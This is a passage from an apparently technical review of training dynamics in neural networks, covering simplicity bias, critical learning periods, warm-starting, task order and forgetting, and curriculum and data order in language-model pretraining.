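Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test to longer combinations. They trained networks that could represent interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, and used them to generate imitations of a collection of children's stories. They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and measured its loss on each imitation. The losses fell together for about 6,000 steps. The loss on the 3-token imitation had nearly stopped falling by 10,000 steps and that on the 9-token imitation by 30,000,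 while the loss on the 33-token imitation was still falling at 100,000. A small model that predicted the next word showed the same sequence.

Because the sampling procedure started from real stories, the imitations may retain traces of longer patterns. Such traces would make the imitations more alike and reduce the differences between the curves, so they are unlikely to have created the sequence.

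### Networks that use only the simplest feature

None of this determines which features a network uses after training. Shah and colleagues designed data sets in which several features could each give the right answer. They measured a feature's complexity by the minimum number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A simple feature has high values for positive examples and low values for negative ones, so one cut separates the classes. A complex feature has values in five or seven bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

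A *randomization test* shows which features a trained network relies on. The experimenter shuffles one feature's values among the test examples and leaves everything else unchanged, which destroys that feature's connection with the labels. If accuracy falls to 50% on a yes-or-no task, the network depends entirely on that feature. If even the network's numerical scores barely change, it ignores the feature.

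When the data had one simple feature and many complex ones, the networks relied entirely on the simple one. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same design learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or data doesn't explain why the first networks ignored them.

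The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone. As a result, small changes to a few digit pixels could make a network misclassify an image even though the photograph still showed the correct class. Neither combining several independently trained networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

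*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) offers a partial theoretical explanation. It proves that in networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights, a few groups of units grow much faster than the rest early in training. The units in each group respond to the same direction in the input. The data determine these directions, and widening the layer doesn't add more, so a wide network can behave like a very small one.

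Their results also complicate the idea that complexity only increases during training. For data whose classes lie at opposite corners of a square, they showed that simplicity bias becomes stronger in the last stage of training, as the loss approaches zero. This result depends on an assumption they checked by experiment. They concluded that features from the middle of training may be more useful for new tasks, and experiments on images that joined digits and photographs supported this.

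Neglect of this kind can be consistent with Bayesian updating. Suppose two rules fit the data perfectly, and each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its prior probability. If the complex rule is 50 bits longer, its posterior probability is about a thousand trillion times smaller than the simple rule's, so a Bayesian would almost ignore it too. A more informative test is whether a network gives up the simple feature when that feature fits the data worse than the complex one.

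Shah and colleagues tested this by making the simple feature uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and leaving the seven-band features perfectly predictive. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples. The networks fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative cases instead of learning a feature that predicted all of them. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this.

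### The price of a complex feature

Marty and colleagues propose a rule for when a network should switch from a simple feature to a complex one. It follows from the two-part message described earlier, which first specifies a model and then the labels. Some label bits may be unavoidable because the labels are partly random, and these cost the same under every model. Leaving them out gives

total cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example

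N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of extra bits per label it takes to encode the labels using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits to specify and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example, while a complex model takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05.

| Training examples | Cost with the simple model | Cost with the complex model |
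|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 3,600 | 1,180 bits | 1,180 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 1,500 bits |

The complex model takes 900 more bits to specify but uses 0.25 fewer bits per example, so the two models' total bit counts are equal at 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. If the complex model needed 1,900 bits in total to specify, the crossover would move to 7,200 examples. If the simple model's excess rose to 0.55 bits per example, the crossover would move to 1,800 examples.

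For a Bayesian whose prior halves with every extra bit, a 25-bit difference in total description length means odds of about 33 million to one. These odds typically favour the simple model at 3,500 examples and the complex one at 3,700, so an ideal learner would switch between them very abruptly.

To apply the rule to networks, Marty and colleagues had to estimate the model bits for each feature. They shuffled all the other features, trained new networks on larger and larger samples, and recorded how well each network predicted the next block of examples. The model bits are the total excess loss before the predictions stop improving. If a network guessed blindly on the first 500 yes-or-no examples and was perfect from then on, the feature would have 500 model bits. A feature is simple in this sense if the network needs few examples to learn it.

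### Coloured digits and watermarks

In these experiments, networks had to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. Each image belonged to one of two hidden groups, or *environments*. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red. In the second, the colours were reversed. Some experiments added a *watermark*, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image. Each environment had its own set of random watermarks, so a network that memorised them could identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour.

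**Colour against shape.** In this scenario, three quarters of the images came from the first environment. Colour alone therefore predicted 75% of the labels and left an excess of 0.81 bits per image. The digit's shape determined the label completely but was harder to learn. The theory predicted that networks would use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many.

**Shape against watermark.** In this experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour was useless without information about the environment. The experimenters also reversed 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so shape predicted only 85% of the labels, while colour and watermark together predicted all of them. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. The theory predicted that networks would rely on shape at intermediate sizes and on watermarks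 at large ones.

The networks switched features in both scenarios at about the predicted training set sizes. Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. As the theory predicts, the networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more watermarks.

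The switches were gradual, though, and near each switch the networks relied partly on both features. Marty and colleagues attribute this to mixed strategies, which their calculation leaves out because every candidate model uses a separate set of features. They tested only small fully connected networks because the method requires many training runs.

The calculation used measurements of each feature in isolation to forecast the outcome when the features competed, so it could have been wrong. But the model bits came from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The agreement therefore shows that a network trades ease of learning against accuracy at close to the predicted rate, but not that features that are easy for a network to learn have short descriptions by any independent standard.

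### Easy to learn is not the same as short

In the experiment with an unreliable simple feature, using that feature alone leaves one unexplained bit for each of the 10% of examples where it is uninformative, or 0.1 bits per example on average. Specifying a seven-band rule takes the same kind of information as specifying the simple rule, plus five more cut points. At a generous ten bits per cut point, the complex rule takes 50 more bits to specify, but it gives the shorter total description after about 500 examples. Judged by total description length, the networks of Shah and colleagues kept the simple feature too long if they had more examples than that.

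The same result may be consistent with the compression account if the complexity of the bands is measured by how hard they are to learn. If a network needs M examples to learn the bands by themselves and predicts poorly until then, encoding the bands takes up to about M bits. Learning them would save that many bits only after about 10M examples. Shah and colleagues checked that their sample was large enough for a network to learn the bands by themselves, but not that it was ten times the size needed for that.

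*Parity* shows even more clearly that a function can have a very short description and still be one of the last that a network learns. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of them is odd or even. For 20 bits, there are 184,756 possible halves, so 18 bits are enough to specify the right one. Elementary algebra can recover it from a few dozen error-free examples. Parity is hard to learn by gradient training because no smaller group of the relevant bits gives any information about the label.

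Paren (2026), *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities of different lengths. The transformers learned better from noisy labels but had difficulty learning long parities, even when these predicted the labels well and training data were plentiful. Noise impaired the fully connected networks more, but they improved steadily with more data. This suggests that the strength of the bias depends on the architecture, but the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture's effect. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and were trained with a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting.

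More data did not always help the transformers learn the harder feature. In one comparison, Paren gave them 30 times as many examples and doubled both their width and the number of training steps, and accuracy on new examples fell. The networks made about 320 passes through the smaller data set but only about 21 through the larger one. Accuracy on the training data was also low, so the larger networks had not learned the rule by the end of training. The effect was weaker when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. This result conflicts with the compression account's assumption that training finds the model that compresses the data best.

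Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Depending on the study, a function counts as simple if a shallow network can imitate it, if its boundary has few straight pieces, if it depends on low-order statistics or if a network learns it from few examples. Earlier studies cited by Das and colleagues found that networks often learn the low-frequency components of a function, which vary slowly, before the high-frequency ones, which oscillate rapidly. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on these frequencies, because several earlier measures work only on carefully controlled data. Paren expects most of these measures to agree on ordinary data. But in the study by Refinetti and colleagues, the single neuron's boundary has one piece at every stage, even though the neuron uses statistics of increasing order.

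These results support the claim that networks tend to use whatever features their architecture can easily learn by gradient steps, and that the evidence for a more complex feature must be strong to displace them. This is narrower than the claim that networks favor the most parsimonious explanation of their data. Parsimony is usually a reason for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, but the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied on a feature that fit worse.

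The feature that is easiest to learn can also be the wrong one to rely on. In the first scenario of Marty and colleagues, a network that relies on colour fails as soon as the environments change, and more training data corrects this. In the second, the more complex rule fails in a new environment, and the network is most reliable with a moderate amount of data, before memorising watermarks becomes worthwhile. Whether simplicity bias helps therefore depends on which feature will still predict the label in new cases, which the training data alone may not show.

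Marty and colleagues trained a new network from random weights for each training set size, so the switch from colour to shape is a difference between networks trained on different amounts of data. The experiments don't show whether a network that had learned to use colour from a few hundred images would switch to shape if it were then trained on thousands more.

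## Experiments that change the order of training data

A network that has already learned to classify digits by colour starts its next stage of training from different weights than a new network would. To find out whether the earlier training still affects the network once it has seen all the data, experimenters have to change the order of training. Few experiments present exactly the same examples in two orders. Many add an extra stage at the start or drop the early examples later, so differences in the results aren't always due to order alone.

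### Blurred images early in training

Kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose sight in that eye. Biologists call the time when such harm is possible a *critical period*. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a counterpart in networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For the first part of training, they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp images, the same number that an unimpaired network received. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with the unimpaired one, and its final error rate was up to three times as high.

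This comparison adds blurred images to one network's training, so it doesn't isolate order. A second experiment comes closer to isolating it, because the blur always lasted 40 epochs and only its starting point varied. The harm peaked at around epoch 30, during the phase when accuracy normally rises fast. Blur introduced much later did little or no damage.

The kind of deficit mattered too. Networks that started with upside-down photographs or scrambled labels recovered fully. Networks that started with random noise suffered, but less than those that started with blurred photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about photographs, whereas a network trained on blurred images learns that photographs have no fine detail. On this account, learning something that later turns out to be wrong does more harm than missing some useful training.

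They also measured how strongly small changes in each layer's weights affected the network's predictions. After long training on blurred images, the last layer had the most influence, because the images contained no fine detail for the lower layers to process. Influence moved back to the middle layers if sharp images were introduced early enough, but barely changed if they were introduced late.

### Continuing from an already trained network

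Many organisations receive their data in instalments. They can avoid training a new network from scratch each time by *warm-starting*, which means continuing from the previous network's weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training networks on a random half of a data set until they converged, and then on all of it. They compared these with networks trained on the full data set from random weights.

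| Model and training method | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

These are accuracies on new CIFAR-10 photographs. The warm-started 18-layer networks fitted their training data just as well as the others, so warm-starting reduced accuracy only on new images. Logistic regression lost little accuracy, as the theory predicts for a convex loss.

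This result is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating than the result on blur. Both halves came from the same collection, so nothing in the first half was misleading, and a Bayesian would lose nothing by seeing it first. Order wasn't the only difference, because the warm-started networks also went through the first half more often. But final accuracy still suffered when Ash and Adams cut the first stage to a few epochs. In another test, they supplied the photographs 1,000 at a time, and the gap widened as more data arrived.

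During the second stage, the new examples produced much larger gradients than the old ones, which the network already fitted. Ash and Adams found that they could even out the gradients by multiplying all the weights by a number below one and adding a little random noise. Shrinking the weights makes a network less confident but leaves most of its classifications unchanged. The adjusted networks generalized as well as networks trained from scratch and fitted the data faster.

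Ash and Adams also tried to close the gap by varying ordinary settings, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batches of 16 to 128 images. Some warm-started networks did match new ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. They seem to have done well by losing what they had learned in the first stage.

### Raising the learning rate again

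*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) suggests that much of this early damage is reversible. The study repeated both experiments with the same 18-layer design. The blur experiment gave the same pattern as the original, with accuracies about one percentage point lower. Warm-starting from 1,000 images (2% of the training set) reduced final accuracy more than the blur did.

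Pawlak's training schedule started with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it by 3% after every epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred images, the rate was below 0.005, so the network had to learn from sharp images at about a twentieth of the rate a new network would start with. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the end of the first stage, the gap from warm-starting disappeared and the gap from blur nearly closed. Higher reset values gave better recovery. Resetting the rate to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs, when the schedule's own rate was still higher than that, widened the gap.

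A falling learning rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant one. But a constant rate may be too low to move a network away from where its early training left it. In the theory of SGD as a noisy sampler, a higher learning rate raises the sampler's temperature, which makes training depend less on its starting point. Ash and Adams's results fit this explanation, since the weights of their successful warm-started networks no longer resembled their starting values.

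These results favour a weaker reading of critical periods than the name suggests. The networks could still learn fine detail, but the usual later training was too gentle to replace what they had learned first. The stronger reading, that the ability is lost permanently, is still in use. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), for example, treats critical periods as an established feature of training and looks for a systematic way to identify when they occur.

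Pawlak also found that changes in brightness or colour saturation early in training did no measurable harm, while moderately strong pixelation or noise lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points under the falling learning-rate schedule. The damage was harder to see when only some classes had corrupted images at first. If five of the ten classes had been corrupted, the network later confused them with the five clean classes, but it did not confuse the clean classes with one another. Pawlak reports that changing the learning rate helped less in this case.

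### A race between two pathways

Large image classifiers are too complicated to show exactly why an early disadvantage lasts. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found that it also lasts in networks that only multiply matrices. Their network has two parallel pathways that receive the same input, and it adds their outputs. They temporarily blocked one pathway, much like covering one eye.

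A smaller version shows the mechanism. Suppose that pathway A has D layers, each multiplying its input by a, and that pathway B has D layers, each multiplying by b. The network's output is then (aᴰ + bᴰ) times the input, and the correct multiplier is 1. For very small gradient steps on the squared error, the weights grow as follows:

growth rate of a = aᴰ⁻¹ × (1 − aᴰ − bᴰ)

growth rate of b = bᴰ⁻¹ × (1 − aᴰ − bᴰ)

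If both weights start at 0.1 and neither pathway is blocked, each pathway supplies half of the final output. If B is blocked until a reaches 0.2, the result depends on the number of layers. With two layers, each weight grows in proportion to its own size, so a stays twice as large as b and pathway A supplies 80% of the final output. With three layers, the larger weight also grows faster relative to its size, and A supplies 99.5%. Blocking B after the network has learned the correct multiplier changes nothing, because no error is left to drive further growth.

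Kleinman and colleagues saw the same dependence on depth in networks of 2 to 13 layers. They also trained a four-layer network at a constant learning rate on data with several features. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. Blocking B in the middle of training affected only features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect. In this model, each feature therefore has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that feature.

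The whole network gives the right output in all these cases, and earlier training affects only how the pathways divide the work. Earlier training did cause errors in a second model, where a deep linear network had to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers. Its guesses were worse if it had first trained on certain other tables. This happened when features learned from the first table fit the known entries of the second but gave wrong values for the missing ones, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

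### Learning an easy or a hard feature first

In ordinary training, a simple feature is easier to compute than a complex one, and the network usually learns it first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate these two advantages. The network received 32 yes-or-no inputs and had to give two answers. The easy answer was a copy of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others.

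Each feature had its own output, so the network could not do well by ignoring the hard one, as Shah and colleagues' networks had done. It learned both and answered almost perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last layer before the outputs. For each feature, they measured the share of the variation in that layer's activity that the feature's value alone could predict.

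The easy feature accounted for a much larger share. In a plot of the layer's activity along its two directions of greatest variation, the points formed two clusters that matched the two values of the easy feature. The hard feature was barely visible in the plot, though the network computed it without error. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while it was learning the hard feature.

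To test the effect of order, the experimenters trained some networks on both features together and others on one feature until they had learned it, before adding the second. Teaching the hard feature first should have reversed the result if the easy feature dominated only because networks learned it first, while order should have made no difference if only complexity mattered. Instead, teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Teaching the easy feature first changed little, since networks learn it first anyway.

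Part of the remaining gap came from how the experimenters had measured the hard feature. A network can compute parity in several ways. For two inputs, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or "the first but not the second" with "the second but not the first". Activity that represents these intermediate steps is part of computing the hard feature, but the first measurement did not count it. Lampinen and colleagues measured again, including all activity that depended on which of the 16 possible patterns the four inputs formed. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature accounted for slightly more activity than the easy one.

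The order in which a network learns features has its own effect, and much of what first looked like an effect of complexity alone comes from the many forms a hard feature can take inside a network. Complexity still matters indirectly, because it determines which feature a network learns first when nobody intervenes. The size of these biases also depends on the network's design and the optimizer, and some combinations reverse them.

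Training order here affects how networks represent what they have learned. Their answers were about equally accurate in every case, so researchers who compare only the accuracy of trained networks would miss the effect. Those who infer what a network computes from its strongest internal signals could wrongly conclude that a network trained on both features had learned only the easy one.

### The same order in every epoch

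The experiments so far changed which data came in which stage. LeDoux used the same data in every epoch and compared four ways of ordering them within an epoch. A small transformer was trained to do addition modulo 9973, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 9973. It trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, or 0.3%. The initial weights, training data and optimizer settings were the same for all four orders.

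| Order of the training examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted in strides of 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Shuffled once, then the same in every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Reshuffled before every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer, the same in every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

With reshuffling, the network memorised every training pair but learned almost nothing that applied to new ones. The stride order arranged the pairs by the remainder when their first number is divided by 99, so that consecutive examples stepped through the numbers 99 at a time. The second order had no deliberate structure but worked almost as well.

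LeDoux attributes the difference to order effects that build up when the order repeats but largely cancel when the data is reshuffled. Starting from the same weights, LeDoux ran the actual epoch and three reshuffled versions of it, then measured how much of the epoch's gradient pointed away from the average of the reshuffled ones. This order-dependent part was 83% to 89% as long as the whole gradient under all four orders. Reshuffling therefore changed the direction of this part each time without making it smaller.

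The network's internal solution supports this account. Networks can solve modular addition by representing each number with waves of several frequencies. Under the stride order, the strongest early frequency was 101, which is 9973 divided by the stride of 99, rounded. It was strongest with all six random seeds that LeDoux tried, although each seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of training pairs. The stride was a property of the order, not of any single example. Under the fixed random order, the strongest early frequency was 2205.

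Sorting by the correct answer fails for the more familiar reason that each batch trains the network to give a handful of answers, and the next batch trains it to give others. There were about 30 training examples for each answer, so a batch of 256 covered only eight or nine consecutive answers.

The size of the reported effect is uncertain. It comes from a single-author preprint on one toy task, and nobody appears to have published a replication or critique. LeDoux ran the reshuffled version with only one seed, while the fixed random order succeeded with all six seeds and the stride order with five. Reshuffling may also have delayed learning beyond 5,000 epochs, as in grokking, rather than prevented it. In an easier version, with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs used for training, the reshuffled network did learn the rule. The fixed orders were only about 20% faster, again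 in a single run.

Modular addition is also an unusually favourable task, because its solution consists of waves and almost any repeated order of the numbers contains some regular waves by chance. LeDoux acknowledges that repetition alone might not help in other domains. Still, the experiment is rare in that every network saw the same examples equally often in each epoch, so only their order differed.

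### Forgetting

When early examples never return, later examples can have more influence on the network. Researchers often measure the resulting forgetting with *backward transfer*, which is the network's final accuracy on each earlier task minus its accuracy just after learning that task, averaged over those tasks. A negative value means the network forgot.

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, measured forgetting with six tasks of ten image classes each, drawn from a 100-class dataset. They trained a small fully connected network on each example once, without returning to earlier tasks.

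| Examples per task | Backward transfer, in percentage points | Final accuracy over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | −18.0 | 44.4% |
| 2,500 | −24.8 | 42.5% |
| 5,000 | −25.3 | 39.5% |

More data per task made the network worse overall. A larger task means more gradient steps on that task alone, which moves the weights further from what the earlier tasks required. A Bayesian with a suitable model would, on average, make better predictions with extra examples of every task. The researchers saw the same trend with handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged differently for each task, where backward transfer fell from +3.0 points with 1,500 examples per task to −15.6 with 5,000.

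### Which order of tasks loses least

The order in which a network learns a series of tasks may affect how much it retains. Cao and colleagues tested this with two similar tasks and four unrelated ones, moving the second similar task progressively further from the first. Final accuracy on the photographs was 23.6% when the similar tasks were adjacent and 21.7% when all four unrelated tasks came between them. On the rearranged digits, it fell from 75.4% to 73.6%. Placing similar tasks together therefore helped, though by less than two percentage points in both cases.

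Li and Hiratani (2025) give the opposite advice in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*. They derived a formula for the final error of a linear network that learns each task fully before starting the next. The formula led them to recommend, as rules of thumb, placing dissimilar tasks next to each other and the most typical task last.

Suppose the inputs of task B have a correlation of 0.5 with those of both A and C, while the inputs of A and C have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. If the correct outputs are perfectly correlated across tasks, the formula gives a total error of 0.20 for the order A, B, C and 0.07 for A, C, B. In both orders, all the errors are on the first two tasks. Ending with B causes less error on the other two because B is more similar to A and C than they are to each other. The rule about typical tasks therefore uses the recency effect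 by putting the task that best represents the others last, where it has the most influence.

With five tasks in a similar chain, Li and Hiratani found that the worst order produced about seven times as much error as the best. Training on the tasks in order along the chain was among the worst. They also tested the rules on networks that learned a series of image classification tasks with two classes each, and estimated how similar two tasks were by training a network on one and testing it on the other. On three image datasets, both rules gave higher average accuracy than their opposites and than random orders.

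The amount of training per task may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Hiratani trained each task to convergence, whereas Cao and colleagues trained on each task's data once. Cao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting for convex losses. With few examples per task, the limit is lower when similar tasks are close together. With many examples, it is lower when they are far apart, which agrees with Li and Hiratani. But actual forgetting may not follow the upper limit, and the amount of data at which the better order switches has no clear counterpart in a network with a non-convex loss. The theory could therefore have been consistent with either experimental result. For now, there is better evidence that task order matters than for any general rule for choosing it.

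### Passing a posterior from task to task

In principle, a learner that uses each task's posterior as the prior for the next avoids this kind of forgetting, but practical versions had worked poorly. One version, which approximates the posterior with a simple bell-shaped distribution, retained hardly more than ordinary SGD on a standard test that splits the ten digits into five tasks. The approximation seemed a likely cause.

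Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*. Given enough time, this method samples weights from the true posterior. It takes far too much computation for large networks, so they tested a network with ten hidden units on five simple tasks, each requiring it to separate two groups of points in a plane. The method gave perfect accuracy when the network was trained on all five tasks together, so the network could represent a solution to all of them.

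When the tasks came one at a time, the network forgot the earlier ones, and the better sampler did not noticeably improve on the bell-shaped approximation. The difficulty arose between tasks, because a sampler produces a finite list of weight settings, but the next round of Bayesian updating needs a prior that assigns a probability density to every possible setting. The researchers therefore fitted a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions to the samples and used it as the next prior.

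This fit was good by the usual check, because weights drawn from the mixture performed the current task as well as the original samples did. But the mixture had lost probability in regions that mattered for later tasks. Suppose that 1% of the true posterior after the first task lies on weights that can also solve the second. Exact updating on enough data from the second task would move nearly all the probability to those weights. If the fitted prior gives them almost no probability, updating will instead favour weights that solve only the second task.

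Kessler and colleagues also describe a learner that forgets even though its Bayesian updating is exact. The learner estimates a single number from data scattered around −1 in the first task and around +1 in the second. With 110 observations from each task, the estimate moves to about −1 and then back to about 0, so the learner gets worse on the first task while it learns the second. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, the estimate ends at about 0.8.

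There is no order effect here, because the final estimate would be the same if the second task came first. The model has only one average and the data have two, so it can't fit both tasks in either order. Poor performance on an earlier task therefore doesn't by itself show that a learner gave late evidence too much weight. We also need to check whether the reverse order would give a different result, or whether the same model could do both tasks if it learned them together. The small network could do all five of its tasks when it learned them together, so its forgetting did come from the sequential training.

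Kessler and colleagues conclude that updating all of a network's weights by Bayesian methods is the wrong approach. Their alternative applies exact updates only to a few quantities, such as the average internal representation of each class, and trains the rest of the network by gradient steps. It also stores 200 examples from each task and mixes them into later training. On the split digits, it reached an average accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 33.0% for the bell-shaped approximation without stored examples and 53.0% with them. Part of the improvement comes from reusing old examples, which makes the training less sequential.

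### Primacy and recency

Primacy appeared when the network could fit the later data without moving far from the weights it had learned from the early data. In the warm-start experiments, the network already fitted the first half of the data, which stayed in the training set. In the blur experiments, the classes stayed the same and only the fine detail was new. Small learning rates made primacy stronger in both. Recency appeared when the early examples were no longer in the training data and the network reused the same weights for later tasks. It grew with the number of training steps on each new task. LeDoux's result fits neither pattern. The examples were repeated in a cycle, so none was early or late for long, and the effect depended mainly on the order staying the same.

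The learning rate may also link the two effects. Raising it after the first stage removed most of the early data's unwanted influence, but the warm-started networks that recovered best seem to have lost most of what they learned in that stage. This loss reduces accuracy only slightly when the early examples are still in the training set, because the network can learn them again. If those examples are no longer there, the higher learning rate is likely to increase forgetting.

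## Studies of data order in training language models

Language models are first trained on a broad mixture of web pages, code, books and other sources. This stage, *pretraining*, uses by far the most text. Further pretraining, or *mid-training*, uses a smaller and more selective mixture. *Fine-tuning* then uses much smaller data sets, such as documents from one field or instructions paired with good answers. Developers often call their own fine-tuning *post-training*, and their customers may fine-tune the finished model again.

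Order could matter more in language model training than in the experiments with digits and photographs. Pretraining usually makes a single pass through its data, so the model doesn't see a late example at any earlier point in training.

Researchers have less control over data order with large language models than with small classifiers. They can't train a large language model a million times, as Mingard and colleagues did with their digit classifiers, so they often compare single runs. The text comes from very different sources, so sorting it by one property changes others too. Training stages tend to differ in data quantity and learning rate as well as position.

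### Sorting the pretraining text

A *curriculum* is a planned order for the training data, usually from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested three curricula on Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, and one of them on a model with 1 billion weights. They cut the Pile, a large public text collection, into pieces of 2,048 tokens and used the same pieces in every run. One curriculum sorted the pieces by the age at which people typically learn the words in them, another by how common the words are, and the third by the variety of verbs. For comparison, they trained models on the pieces in random order. The longest runs covered 300 billion tokens.

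In one study, researchers measured 14 properties of networks at intervals during training and used a statistical model to sort these snapshots into five phases. The smallest networks passed through the phases in the same sequence whatever the order of the training data, but the time they spent in each phase varied. Because the researchers used one statistical model for all the data orders, the phases were bound to be the same, and only the path through them could differ. Five phases are also a coarse description, so two runs could pass through the same phases while learning different things.

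On grammar tests, sorting the training data by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about nine percentage points on average, though not in the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most" by about 14 points.

Random order had a disadvantage late in the training of small models. In models with up to 160 million weights, a few directions came to dominate the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into predictions, and the loss began to rise. The curricula largely prevented this. However, 300 billion tokens is an extreme amount for such small models, about 21,000 tokens per weight in the smallest. At 410 million weights, the differences between orders mostly disappeared, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat their run with a billion weights as evidence of a lasting advantage.

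Sorting also changed when each source of text appeared. The word-frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late. A model that finishes on web text has trained on it just before the researchers test it, so a recency effect could explain some of the differences. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage in accuracy, which shows that direction matters. But this also reversed the sequence of sources, so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and subject matter.

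### Selecting text and ordering it

If a curriculum puts the cleanest text first, a model whose training stops early has effectively trained on a filtered data set. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, tried to separate this effect from the effect of order. They trained more than 200 models, most with half a billion weights, and scored text by properties such as length, readability and variety of vocabulary.

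In the strictest comparison, every model saw the same 10 billion tokens. Most of the sorted runs were ahead of the random run for about the first 4 billion, but their lead then shrank. Sorting by vocabulary variety gave a best average score 1.8% above the random run's, with 17.9% fewer training steps. Across all the experiments, the successful curricula needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to match random order.

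Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the gain from sorting came from the selection of text and how much from its order. They took the text that a sorted run had trained on before reaching its highest score, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on randomly chosen text but worse than the sorted run, so selection accounted for part of the gain and order for the rest. This comparison slightly favours order, because the researchers chose the cut-off at the point where the sorted run scored highest.

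The most durable gain came from using a curriculum only at the start. A model trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and then 10 billion shuffled ones scored up to 3.5% higher than one trained only on shuffled text. The advantage was about 3.1% in a longer run of 100 billion tokens.

Two features of the experiments make these gains hard to generalize. Some of the curricula changed the mixture of text as well as its order, including one that took about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest tenth of the text and less than 1% from the easiest tenth. The learning rate was also constant, whereas most developers reduce it towards the end of training, which would give the hard text at the end of a curriculum less influence.

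Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, report larger gains from a different way of sorting. They first trained a model in random order and measured how closely each document's gradient matched the average gradient. Typical documents score high on this measure. They then trained new models on about 10 million words of text, with the documents sorted by this score. Compared with random order, accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points for one type of model and more than 4 for another.

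Neither direction of sorting was consistently better, which weakens the case for training models on easy material first. The size of the gains is also uncertain. Schoenegger and colleagues trained one model for each combination of curriculum, data set and model type, so each set of comparisons uses a single run in random order as its baseline. If that run happened to go badly, the gains from every curriculum would be overstated.

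### Starting with a different kind of text

Developers can also switch abruptly from one kind of text to another, whereas sorting changes the mixture gradually. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion weights. They trained some on English throughout, and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half and mostly English for the second. At all three sizes, the others ended with a higher loss on English.

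Harwani and Zheng call this *primacy bias*. But these models also saw less English in total, which could raise their loss even if order had no effect. The researchers answer that each half was long enough for training to largely converge. A stricter test would give both groups the same amounts of English and code, and change only which came first.

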